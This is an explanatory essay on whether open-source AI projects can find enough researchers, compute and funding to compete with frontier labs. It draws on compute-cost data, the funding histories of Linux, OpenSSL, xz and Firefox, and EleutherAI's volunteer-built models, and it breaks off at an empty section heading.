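# Whether open-source AI projects can find the researchers and money to compete with large technology companies

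## What open-source AI projects are and what competing costs

Open-source AI projects build AI models and release them for others to download, run and change. Most recent projects build language models, which learn to predict text from a very large number of examples. Further training turns these models into assistants that can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Volunteers, charities, universities, governments, start-ups and a few large companies all run such projects. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights of those models private.

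The cost of working at the frontier, meaning on the most capable current models, has risen very quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Whether open projects can find the money and researchers to compete at that price depends partly on what "open" and "compete" mean.

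### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. Customers send requests to it through Anthropic's service or its partners' and never hold a copy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, is an open-weight model. Its weights became public on November 4, 2026, so anyone with enough GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) can run or adapt it. Moonshot has kept its training data secret.

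Olmo 3 is a fully open model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released it in November 2025 with its weights, training data and training code, so another laboratory can repeat the work, change one part of it and see the effect.

Some releases do not fit into one group. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, describes a spectrum in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*. Lambert places the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all of it. Licences matter too, since some open-weight developers require companies above a set revenue to sign a separate agreement.

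The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. Developers must release the weights, the code that trained and runs the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to release the data, partly because sharing some of it, such as medical records, may be illegal. The OSI's standard is therefore stricter than open-weight and slightly less strict than fully open.

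Few prominent releases meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a September survey from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, covers sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. Beside this finding, Mozilla prints ten criteria from the OSI's older software definition, which has no clause on training data. The sixteen evidently leave out fully open models, because the survey's introduction praises a Swiss national model whose makers released weights, data and code.

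### What goes into a model

Developers first gather web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and settle on a mixture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best-known public training recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes. Their largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, about ten million times fewer than a frontier run, so the split may well be different at full scale. If it holds even roughly, open-weight developers who don't release their data are withholding one of the most valuable parts of their work.

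Experiments come next and continue throughout development. Researchers test many ideas for filtering data, arranging the network or setting the learning rate, and most don't help. They start with small models, then test the ideas that worked on larger ones, because some gains vanish as models grow. Developers also use compute to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release.

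Developers use the recipe chosen through testing for a single, full-size final pretraining run. Thousands of GPUs work for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text. The resulting model is capable but awkward, and may continue a question instead of answering it.

Post-training turns it into something useful. Developers train it on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. The effect can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat the company's o3 on pretraining and lost to it on the index, by 137 to 149. (The index scores come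 from differing test set-ups, so small differences mean little.)

The fifth ingredient is staff. Researchers think of the ideas and write the code, and compute shows which ideas work, so a shortage of either holds back the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

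With these exponents, doubling staff speeds progress up by about 46 percent and doubling compute speeds it up by about 37 percent, if the other stays fixed. A project with as many good researchers as a rival but a tenth of the compute would move at roughly 35 percent of the rival's speed. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, and the formula leaves out the chance to copy what others have already found, which matters a lot to open projects.

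### The final run and the larger bill behind it

The cost of a model given in news reports is usually that of the final training run, which is fairly easy to estimate. It is the number of operations divided by the number one GPU actually performs in an hour, multiplied by the price of a GPU-hour. Denain and Wu (2026) make such an estimate possible in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. They assume that a common Nvidia chip, the H800, achieves 15 to 35 percent of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second in pretraining, and that an hour on it costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those rates, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $120 million and $560 million, or about $250 million at the midpoint of each range. Smaller runs cost much less. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of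 millions of dollars to train (statement reproduced in Willison 2025).

Denain and Wu then compared final runs with the rest of companies' spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6 percent of it. For two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings made the comparison possible, the shares were 22.6 percent (MiniMax, out of $141 million) and 12.3 percent (Z.ai, out of $216 million). MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. In each case, roughly four-fifths to nine-tenths of the money went on experiments and other research. The gap between final runs and other research may be smaller when measured in computing operations instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a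 final run.

Epoch AI also compared the companies' spending on research compute with their other costs in 2025. Its figures for Anthropic are based on press reports of the company's projections and do not separate staff costs from other expenses.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion, with other costs | | $9.7 billion |
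| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million | $314 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million | $312 million |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. Volunteer labour therefore saves an open project the smaller of these two costs.

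The 2026 figures are much larger. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, so customers now pay for much of the research. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

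AI laboratories rely on the companies that build data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This money buys buildings, power equipment and chips that will be used for years by many kinds of customers, including some who run open models, so it should not be read as the price of a model. But it gives these companies priority access to scarce computing power, which open projects mostly have to rent or ask for.

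Many final training runs in 2026 appear to have been smaller than spending on this scale would suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. He credits most of the recent growth in what models can do to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same compute. The 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to a clarification from another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply in the same discussion suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

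Kaplan nonetheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better methods also depends on compute, because it takes a great many experiments. A government, a rich foundation or a well-funded start-up could fund an open project's training run of 10^26 operations, at a few hundred million dollars, but almost none of them could afford several billion dollars of experiments a year.

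Followers may not need to repeat all those experiments, however. Denain and Wu list several shortcuts: followers can draw on published papers and rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its outputs, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research spending than they do at OpenAI. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, so the evidence from these three companies doesn't settle the question. Frontier laboratories publish little about their best methods, which makes it harder for open projects to benefit from algorithmic progress than from cheaper chips.

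### Three meanings of "compete"

The most demanding way to compete is to match the best model available. A project that tries this has to keep finding money for research, because the best model changes every few months. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Closed laboratories may also pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Developers whose models run on other people's machines see much less of that feedback.

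A project can also aim to be good enough for a particular job at a lower price. Many tasks, such as sorting documents or filling in forms, do not become more valuable when a cleverer model does them, and Lambert expects open models to gain ground in such repetitive work. In Mozilla's September survey, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60 percent of the price. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight, though OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Low prices may not last. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, more than doubled its price for generated text in August. A cheap model also still needs people to run it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production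 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than ability.

Finally, a project can compete by producing knowledge that others build on, even if its model is years behind the frontier. Patel and Han could compare data and recipes only because other people had published both, and they scored their models with a test suite from Ai2. Open weights alone would not have been enough for that work. Users of such knowledge have little reason to pay for it, so these projects depend on grants, donations and public money.

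### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a delay. They take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it.

The most recent measurement, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the index's scale stays the same over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

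The measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka's figures for earlier models, on the day each came out, were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend. The method counts only models that the public could use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

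On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI reported in its June bulletin that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. On September 1, Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on the same index.

Mozilla also used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete half the time. By this measure, open models were 4.4 months behind closed models, which could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close in less than a year if these rates continued. I would not rely on that projection, because the fit is a simplified reproduction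 of METR's method and Epoch AI's own trend ran the other way for part of the period.

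## Linux and OpenSSL: how open-source software came to be paid for

Programmers gave away valuable software, and argued about who should pay for it, long before anyone released a language model. Their best-known success is the operating system Linux. Its core, the kernel, manages a computer's hardware and shares it among running programs. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Finland, released the first version of the kernel in 1991, with about 10,000 lines of code. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman (2017) reported in the *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* that Linux ran on 82 percent of the world's smartphones and handled 90 percent of the public cloud workload.

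Torvalds chose a licence from the Free Software Foundation, which the programmer Richard Stallman had started in the 1980s. Anyone may use and change code under this licence, but anyone who distributes a changed version must publish its source code (the form of a program that people write and read) on the same terms. A company therefore cannot sell an improved kernel and keep the improvements secret. Bruce Perens, who worked on Linux at Hewlett-Packard, credited the licence with getting Hewlett-Packard and IBM to collaborate, though they had rarely worked well together before.

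### From volunteers to employees

Volunteers wrote the early kernel, but employees write most of it now. Jonathan Corbet, an editor at the Linux news site LWN, counts the changes in each release and works out who employs their authors from email addresses, notes in the code and direct questions. The latest two rows below come from Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026) and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026). The last column counts everyone with an unknown employer as a volunteer.

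| Kernel versions | Changes | Authors known to be unpaid | Employer unknown | Paid, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 to 4.13 (October 2016 to September 2017) | about 83,000 | 8.2% | 4.1% | 87.7% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 14,344 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| 7.0 (April 2026) | 14,251 | 4.2% | 11.7% | 84.1% |

Authors known to be unpaid made 14.6 percent of the changes counted in the 2012 edition of the kernel report, and their share has since fallen by more than two-thirds. But the unknown group has grown, and some of its members are surely volunteers, so the figures don't show whether volunteering is still shrinking. Paid staff do at least five-sixths of the work. All these figures are approximate, because some company employees write kernel code in their own time.

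Corbet and Kroah-Hartman attribute the decline in unpaid contributions to a shortage of kernel developers, which means that people who get code accepted soon receive job offers. Many newcomers are now paid from the start. Of the 1,670 people who first contributed in the period the 2017 report covers, 999 already worked for a company and only 266 were known volunteers.

Employees also approve most changes to the kernel. Each part of the kernel has a maintainer, a developer who reviews proposed changes and signs off on the good ones. In version 6.19, unpaid maintainers gave 1.6 percent of these sign-offs, and maintainers with no known employer gave 3.1 percent. Meta's staff wrote only 2.6 percent of the changes but signed off on 11.8 percent, more than any other company's staff.

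The Linux kernel project is still growing. Version 7.3, which Torvalds released on October 18, 2026, set records with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). It had 807 first-time contributors, up from 489 in April and 333 in February.

### Why companies pay

Intel's staff wrote 10.8 percent of the changes in version 7.0, the largest share of any company. Corbet's list of the twenty largest contributors includes eight companies that design or make chips, among them AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia. Together the eight account for 32 percent of the changes. Much of this work is on drivers, the code that lets the kernel operate a particular device. A chip that Linux can't use is hard to sell to anyone who runs Linux, and no other company has much reason to write the driver for it, so the chipmaker has to contribute the work itself.

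*Strategy Letter V* (2002), by the programmer Joel Spolsky, explains why companies pay programmers to write free software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises, so a company can gain by paying to make its product's complements cheaper. Transmeta, a chip company, hired Linus Torvalds and paid him to work on Linux because every chip needs an operating system. IBM, which was becoming a consulting business, also stood to gain from free software because customers who spend less on software have more to spend on consultants.

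The principle doesn't explain every case. Spolsky could not make sense of Sun Microsystems, which sold computers but promoted Java, a technology that made its computers easier to replace by letting programs run on any maker's machine. He also conceded that the browser company Netscape may have released its code because its programmers wanted to, rather than as a strategy.

IBM's decision to fund Linux is the best documented. *Behind the Big Blue Wall* (Abreu, 2001) traces it to engineers who had been working on open-source projects for years, including a programmer in Germany who was trying to run Linux on IBM's mainframes. IBM had missed the rise of the personal computer, and its losses had reached $8 billion by 1993. Its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, did not want to miss another change. In December 2000 he announced that IBM would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year, although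 Linux threatened IBM's own operating system, AIX, which had brought in about $257 million in 1999.

Only part of IBM's $1 billion went to developing Linux. Vaughan-Nichols, in *IBM and Linux*, quotes an IBM spokesperson who said that the money also covered marketing, sales and advertising. Two industry analysts pointed out that the division spending it also worked on AIX. IBM would not give a breakdown, which makes it hard to check one executive's statement that the company had recouped most of the money within a year through sales of software and systems. IBM did adapt Linux to its own machines, release a file system (the software that organises data on a disk) and pay developers.

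Other companies sold help with the free software itself. According to Stratechery's *IBM's Old Playbook*, Red Hat's founders decided early that they were in the services business, since anyone could copy their software, and IBM later bought the company for $34 billion. Red Hat's staff wrote 6.5 percent of the changes in Linux 7.0 and IBM's other staff wrote 1.8 percent, so IBM now pays for about one change in twelve.

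### Why people work unpaid

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole found it startling that skilled programmers would give their work away. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) treat the decision as a sum:

net benefit = (immediate benefit − immediate cost) + delayed reward

The immediate benefits include any wages and a program that does what its author needs. In return, the programmer mostly gives up time that could have gone into something else. Delayed rewards include job offers, access to investors and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these rewards as signalling because programmers earn all of them by showing skill to an audience.

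Signalling talent is a stronger motive when the audience can see the work, when effort clearly affects the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the person's ability. Open source meets all three conditions well. Anyone can read the code, see who wrote it and judge how hard the problem was, while outsiders see only a closed company's finished product. Programmers also learn open code at school, which makes it easier for them to start contributing.

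Lerner and Tirole drew on three projects: the Apache web server, which sends pages to browsers; the Perl programming language; and Sendmail, which routes email. Each project's founder was trying to solve a problem at work. Apache's first contributors were mostly system administrators who needed a better web server, and companies such as IBM later hired many of its skilled programmers. The theory also predicts that volunteers will neglect good documentation and easy interfaces for beginners, because few other programmers notice that work, while they admire work on an operating system.

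The kernel figures partly support this. Volunteers who show skill in public get hired, so quickly that unpaid work has become a small share of the total. But most of the code is now written as ordinary paid work, so reputation is a better explanation of how some people get in than of who writes most of the code. Developers who gave their reasons in the 2017 report mentioned both reputation and pay. One wrote of being recognised by equals, an Intel engineer's answer began "It pays well," and another developer said the work was fun and also a way to earn a living.

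Lerner and Tirole also expected companies to spend little on open source unless those that benefited formed a consortium, since each could wait for the others to pay. This was too pessimistic for Linux. Corbet counted 225 employers whose staff contributed to version 7.0, and most of them assign their own staff to the parts they need instead of paying into a common fund.

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for having many contributors in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Adding people to a software team often slows it down, because they have to coordinate. Raymond argued that finding bugs is different because people can search separately. In a large enough crowd, he argued, somebody will run into each bug and somebody, perhaps a different person, will see how to fix it.

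Linux has many occasional contributors. In any release covered by the 2017 report, about a third of the developers contributed only one change. More than 4,000 changes in that period credited someone for reporting a bug, though the most productive reporter was an automatic testing service that Intel runs. Most newcomers don't stay: Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022 and found that 36 percent appeared in only one release, while just under 20 percent contributed to a release in 2025.

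Linux has too few people to review the changes that contributors submit. One person, Charles Keepax, reviewed 310 changes in the 70 days before version 6.19, more than four a day. AI tools have since made changes much easier to produce. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 networking changes queued as new development for version 7.3 were minor fixes and tidying driven by AI tools. He described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", even though they use several frontier models to help with reviews. Lerner and Tirole warned in 2000 that sorting through poor contributions could swamp volunteers. On Linux, paid staff do most of this sorting, and they are struggling too.

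### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts internet traffic, including much of what passes between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone read pieces of a vulnerable server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The code failed to check the length of a message, and it had been open for anyone to inspect for about two years.

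Very few people were paid to inspect OpenSSL's code. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, told LinuxInsider that the developers were mostly part-time volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. A foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, but in five years it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year, according to a post by Marquess quoted in *economics of free software* (2014). OpenSSL had one full-time employee, and Marquess thought it needed half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. The publicity around Heartbleed brought in roughly two hundred donations totaling about $9,000, mostly from individuals.

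Many large companies relied on both Linux and OpenSSL, but they needed different things from each. A chipmaker needs a Linux driver for its own chips and has to write it. Every user of OpenSSL needed the same careful review of shared code, and each could hope that someone else was doing it. Linux Pro Magazine's *Who pays free crypto developers?* observed that the successful projects seemed to be those whose developers worked for, or received substantial money from, the companies that benefited.

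The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that companies fund, responded with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which collected money from large technology companies for neglected projects. The initiative paid for two people to work full time on OpenSSL for three years, and for a security audit. It also gave $60,000 to Werner Koch, who more or less alone maintained GnuPG, a widely used program for encrypting email. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* mentions hundreds of similar stories, including that of a couple of people who largely maintained the system that keeps the world's computer clocks in step.

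This was a consortium of the kind Lerner and Tirole had in mind, and it came about only after a disaster. It was also temporary, and OpenSSL (2023) later described the money as a short-term measure. The project had since tried contracts for particular features, which helped but were not a source of "reliable sustainable revenue", and sponsorship varied from year to year. On its *Sponsorship and Donations* page, OpenSSL still asks companies to buy support contracts or become sponsors, with a top tier of $75,000 a year or more. It is far better off than in 2014, when donations were about $2,000, but it still has to raise its budget every year.

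Cheaper arrangements might work. A programmer who works on the FreeBSD operating system and on Varnish, a program that speeds up websites, argued in ACM Queue that a dozen companies are enough to pay one excellent developer to work on a project full time. The programmer advises skipping foundations and tax deductions and having the developer invoice each company. This suits a well-known developer with a few loyal business users, but it does much less for a small component that companies don't know they depend on.

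### xz and Firefox

The xz file compression tools, which come with most versions of Linux, are one such component. One unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained them for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a second maintainer. Collin, who had written that he had mental health problems and that xz was a hobby, gradually gave Tan more control. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux machines.

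Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published what he found on March 29, 2024. The backdoor had reached only test versions of the main Linux systems and a few others that update quickly. Raymond could fairly claim this as a success, since Freund was an outsider with access to the code, but it was also very lucky. A decade after Heartbleed, with the Core Infrastructure Initiative over, an exhausted volunteer still maintained software that many companies used. A salary might have given Collin the time to vet a helper properly, though a patient attacker could probably win the trust of a paid maintainer too.

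Mozilla has plenty of money, but most of it comes from one source. Its Firefox browser descends from the code that Netscape released in 1998. Lerner and Tirole counted only about two dozen contributions from outside developers in the early period, and suggested that the interesting problems were already solved and that programmers doubted Netscape's commitment to openness. Firefox became a lasting product because Google pays to be its default search engine. In May 2025, during the US government's antitrust case against Google, Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brings in about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85 percent of this comes from Google. Google therefore provides roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

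Google sells advertising next to search results, so a free browser is a complement to its main product. It also owns Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor. In its antitrust case against Google, the US government asked the court to ban payments for default search placement, including those Google makes to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, said a ban could put Firefox out of business. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive contracts but let Google go on paying. For a time, the survival of the main independent browser depended on a court ruling about another company. Linux does not depend on one company in this way, because the largest employer of its developers pays for only about a tenth of the work.

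### What free software is worth, and what it would cost

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, uses data on the open-source code that companies build into their products and websites to estimate what that code would cost to write. It multiplies the time programmers would need by their wages.

"The Value of Open Source Software" estimates that rewriting all widely used open-source software from scratch would cost $4.15 billion, or between $1.22 billion and $6.22 billion depending on whether the programmers earn Indian or American wages. This is the software's supply-side value. Its demand-side value, the cost if every company that uses the software had to write its own copy, is $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. The paper also estimates that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on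 software as they do now if open source did not exist. About 5 percent of the developers created 96 percent of the demand-side value.

The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, measures how much duplicate work sharing saves, not how much money a project could collect. Nobody would pay that much, because companies that lost their free software would buy a shared product or write one together instead of each rewriting it. OpenSSL was receiving $2,000 a year in donations while it saved its users a great deal of money.

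The smaller figure, the estimated cost of writing every widely used open-source program, is more relevant to competition in AI. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, more than twice that amount. Open source beat commercial software in many markets with labour that was affordable in total and that thousands of people could supply a little at a time.

### How training a model differs from writing software

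Advocates of open models often compare them to Linux. Lawfare accepts many of the similarities but calls the comparison less compelling than it looks, because most "open" models are less open than the name suggests, cost far more to develop and come from a handful of companies. Whether open models can follow the Linux pattern depends mainly on who gains enough to pay for them, how much it costs to take part, and whether the work can be divided into small pieces.

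Some companies gain enough from open models to pay for them. Nvidia benefits when more people run models on its chips, and a cloud company can earn money by hosting a model that somebody else trained. But most companies that use AI are in the position of OpenSSL's users. They would all like much the same good, free model, and each can wait for the others to pay for it. A chipmaker that wants something from Linux can assign three engineers to its own driver, but a bank that wants a better open model has no obvious way to work on only the part it needs.

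Those who pay for open-source software also influence whom it serves. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that open source missed its original political goal. Sharing code was normal in the early decades of computing, when the buyers of computers wrote much of their own software and AT&T licensed its Unix operating system to university laboratories for as little as $150. The free software movement later set out to give computer users freedom. According to Lerner and Tirole, Stallman was aggrieved that Xerox would not let him improve a printer program. Kelkar argues that the open source that thrives today freed developers rather than users, and describes this as a change in the world around the movement rather than a betrayal.

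Linux largely bears this out. Owners of Android phones use the kernel every day, but hardly any of them could change it. They have gained from cheaper and better products, which matters, but Kelkar is writing about control, which went to programmers and their employers. Kelkar advises the open-weight movement to decide whom it wants to free, because people who agree on releasing weights may want quite different things from them. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, whose essay prompted Kelkar's, wants a research community independent of the big laboratories, says that it needs "people, data, and compute", and calls open weights only "a nice first step". A company that wants a cheap assistant may need only the weights. Since companies have more money than researchers, open-weight models will probably find sponsors more easily than fully open ones.

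The plainest difference between Linux and large AI models is the cost of taking part. Anyone with an ordinary computer can write a kernel change and test it. As Spolsky insisted, the work is not free, because programmers' hours are limited and every project competes for them, but contributors can give a few hours at a time. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $250 million, not counting experiments, so few outsiders can afford to test whether an idea that works on a small model also works at full scale.

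A large model keeps costing money after release because it needs many GPUs for as long as people use it, while another copy of Linux costs almost nothing to run beyond the computer itself. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) concludes that open models need public infrastructure to power and deliver them, as well as public access to the code. Models also become outdated faster than Linux code. The kernel grew from 10,000 lines to almost 25 million by 2017, and contributors could build on code that others had written years before. Developers usually replace a leading model's weights within months, and mainly the data, code and methods carry over, if anyone has published them.

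Splitting up the work may be the hardest of the three to imitate. Lerner and Tirole thought an open project would be unmanageable unless separate teams could work on separate parts with little contact. The Linux kernel is divided into more than 100 sections with their own maintainers. Developers break each addition into small changes, each of which must leave a kernel that still builds and works, and send them to those maintainers. Apache's developers did something similar. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* recounts that Netscape and Microsoft tried to build every feature into their web servers, while Apache stayed simple and let anyone attach an extension without asking permission. Within a few years it was by far the most popular web server.

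Contributors can't divide a training run into parts to improve separately and submit for review, as they can with the Linux kernel, because each training step adjusts billions of weights together. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A kernel maintainer who finds a bad change can remove it, but a developer who finds bad data after pretraining has to correct for it in later training or start again, and either one takes compute.

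Many people can, however, share much of the work around the training run. They can collect and clean data in separate batches, write tests independently, and improve the programs that run finished models. One of these programs, llama.cpp, runs models on ordinary computers, and volunteers built much of it the way others had built Linux.

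## EleutherAI and llama.cpp: what volunteers have built

EleutherAI is the best-known group of volunteers to have trained its own large language models. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had recently announced. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the first members did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI*, an account by five members (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Anyone could join, and nobody received a salary.

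### From the Pile to GPT-NeoX-20B

Leahy still had free access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, through a Google programme for researchers, but the group needed text to train a model on. OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so EleutherAI's members collected their own and called it the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes almost 900 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and Wikipedia. Fourteen of the collections were new. Each source needed its own program to download and clean it, so several people could work at once. Laurence Golding, a web developer who found the group through Reddit, spent a month gathering and processing data.

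To test the mixture, Gao and colleagues trained models about the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on the Pile and on two collections of ordinary web text. The model trained on the Pile was, unsurprisingly, better at predicting text from every part of the Pile. It also did better on separate tests, which is stronger evidence that the variety helped.

Five people received credit for the group's first models, GPT-Neo. The group trained them on Google's chips and then left them on its hard drives for months. GPT-J, built by Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, followed in June 2021. It performed about as well as Curie, which was probably the second-largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold.

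To train a model closer to the full GPT-3, EleutherAI needed more chips than Google was lending it. In January 2021 CoreWeave, a cloud company, offered free GPUs. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the hardware for most of the year. The resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion weights.

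Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, give enough detail to estimate the size of the run. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The run had 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens (words and pieces of words) each, so it took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations. The group's 96 GPUs would need about two months for this at the speed Black and colleagues measured. A run of 10^26 operations is nearly 2,000 times larger.

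The table counts the named authors of each release, so it leaves out occasional helpers.

| Release | Authors | Who supplied the compute | Closed models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (January 2021) | 12 | Collecting the data needed no large training run | GPT-3 had learned mostly from web pages and books |
| GPT-Neo, up to 2.7 billion weights (March 2021) | 5 | Google | The largest GPT-3 had 65 times as many weights |
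| GPT-J, 6 billion weights (June 2021) | 2 | Google | About equal to OpenAI's Curie |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022) | 17 | CoreWeave | GPT-3 had almost nine times as many weights, and the largest closed models had more than 500 billion |
| Pythia, 16 models of up to 12 billion weights (December 2022) | 13 | Stability AI, an image-generation company | The group did not try to match them |

GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest open English-language model when it came out. It beat its nearest open rival, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. The comparison with GPT-3 is less complete because EleutherAI could not afford to run all the tests through OpenAI's paid service.

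A lack of money also limited the training. Black and colleagues could not pay for experiments at full size, so they borrowed most of their settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and set the learning rate between the values used for two of the GPT-3 models. They thought these settings were almost certainly not the best ones. An oversight in the code gave the model a slightly different design from the one they intended. They noticed it too late to start again, though small experiments suggested it did no harm. The run crashed more than once because the volunteers forgot to move saved copies of the model before the storage filled up.

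### Why EleutherAI stopped chasing the largest models

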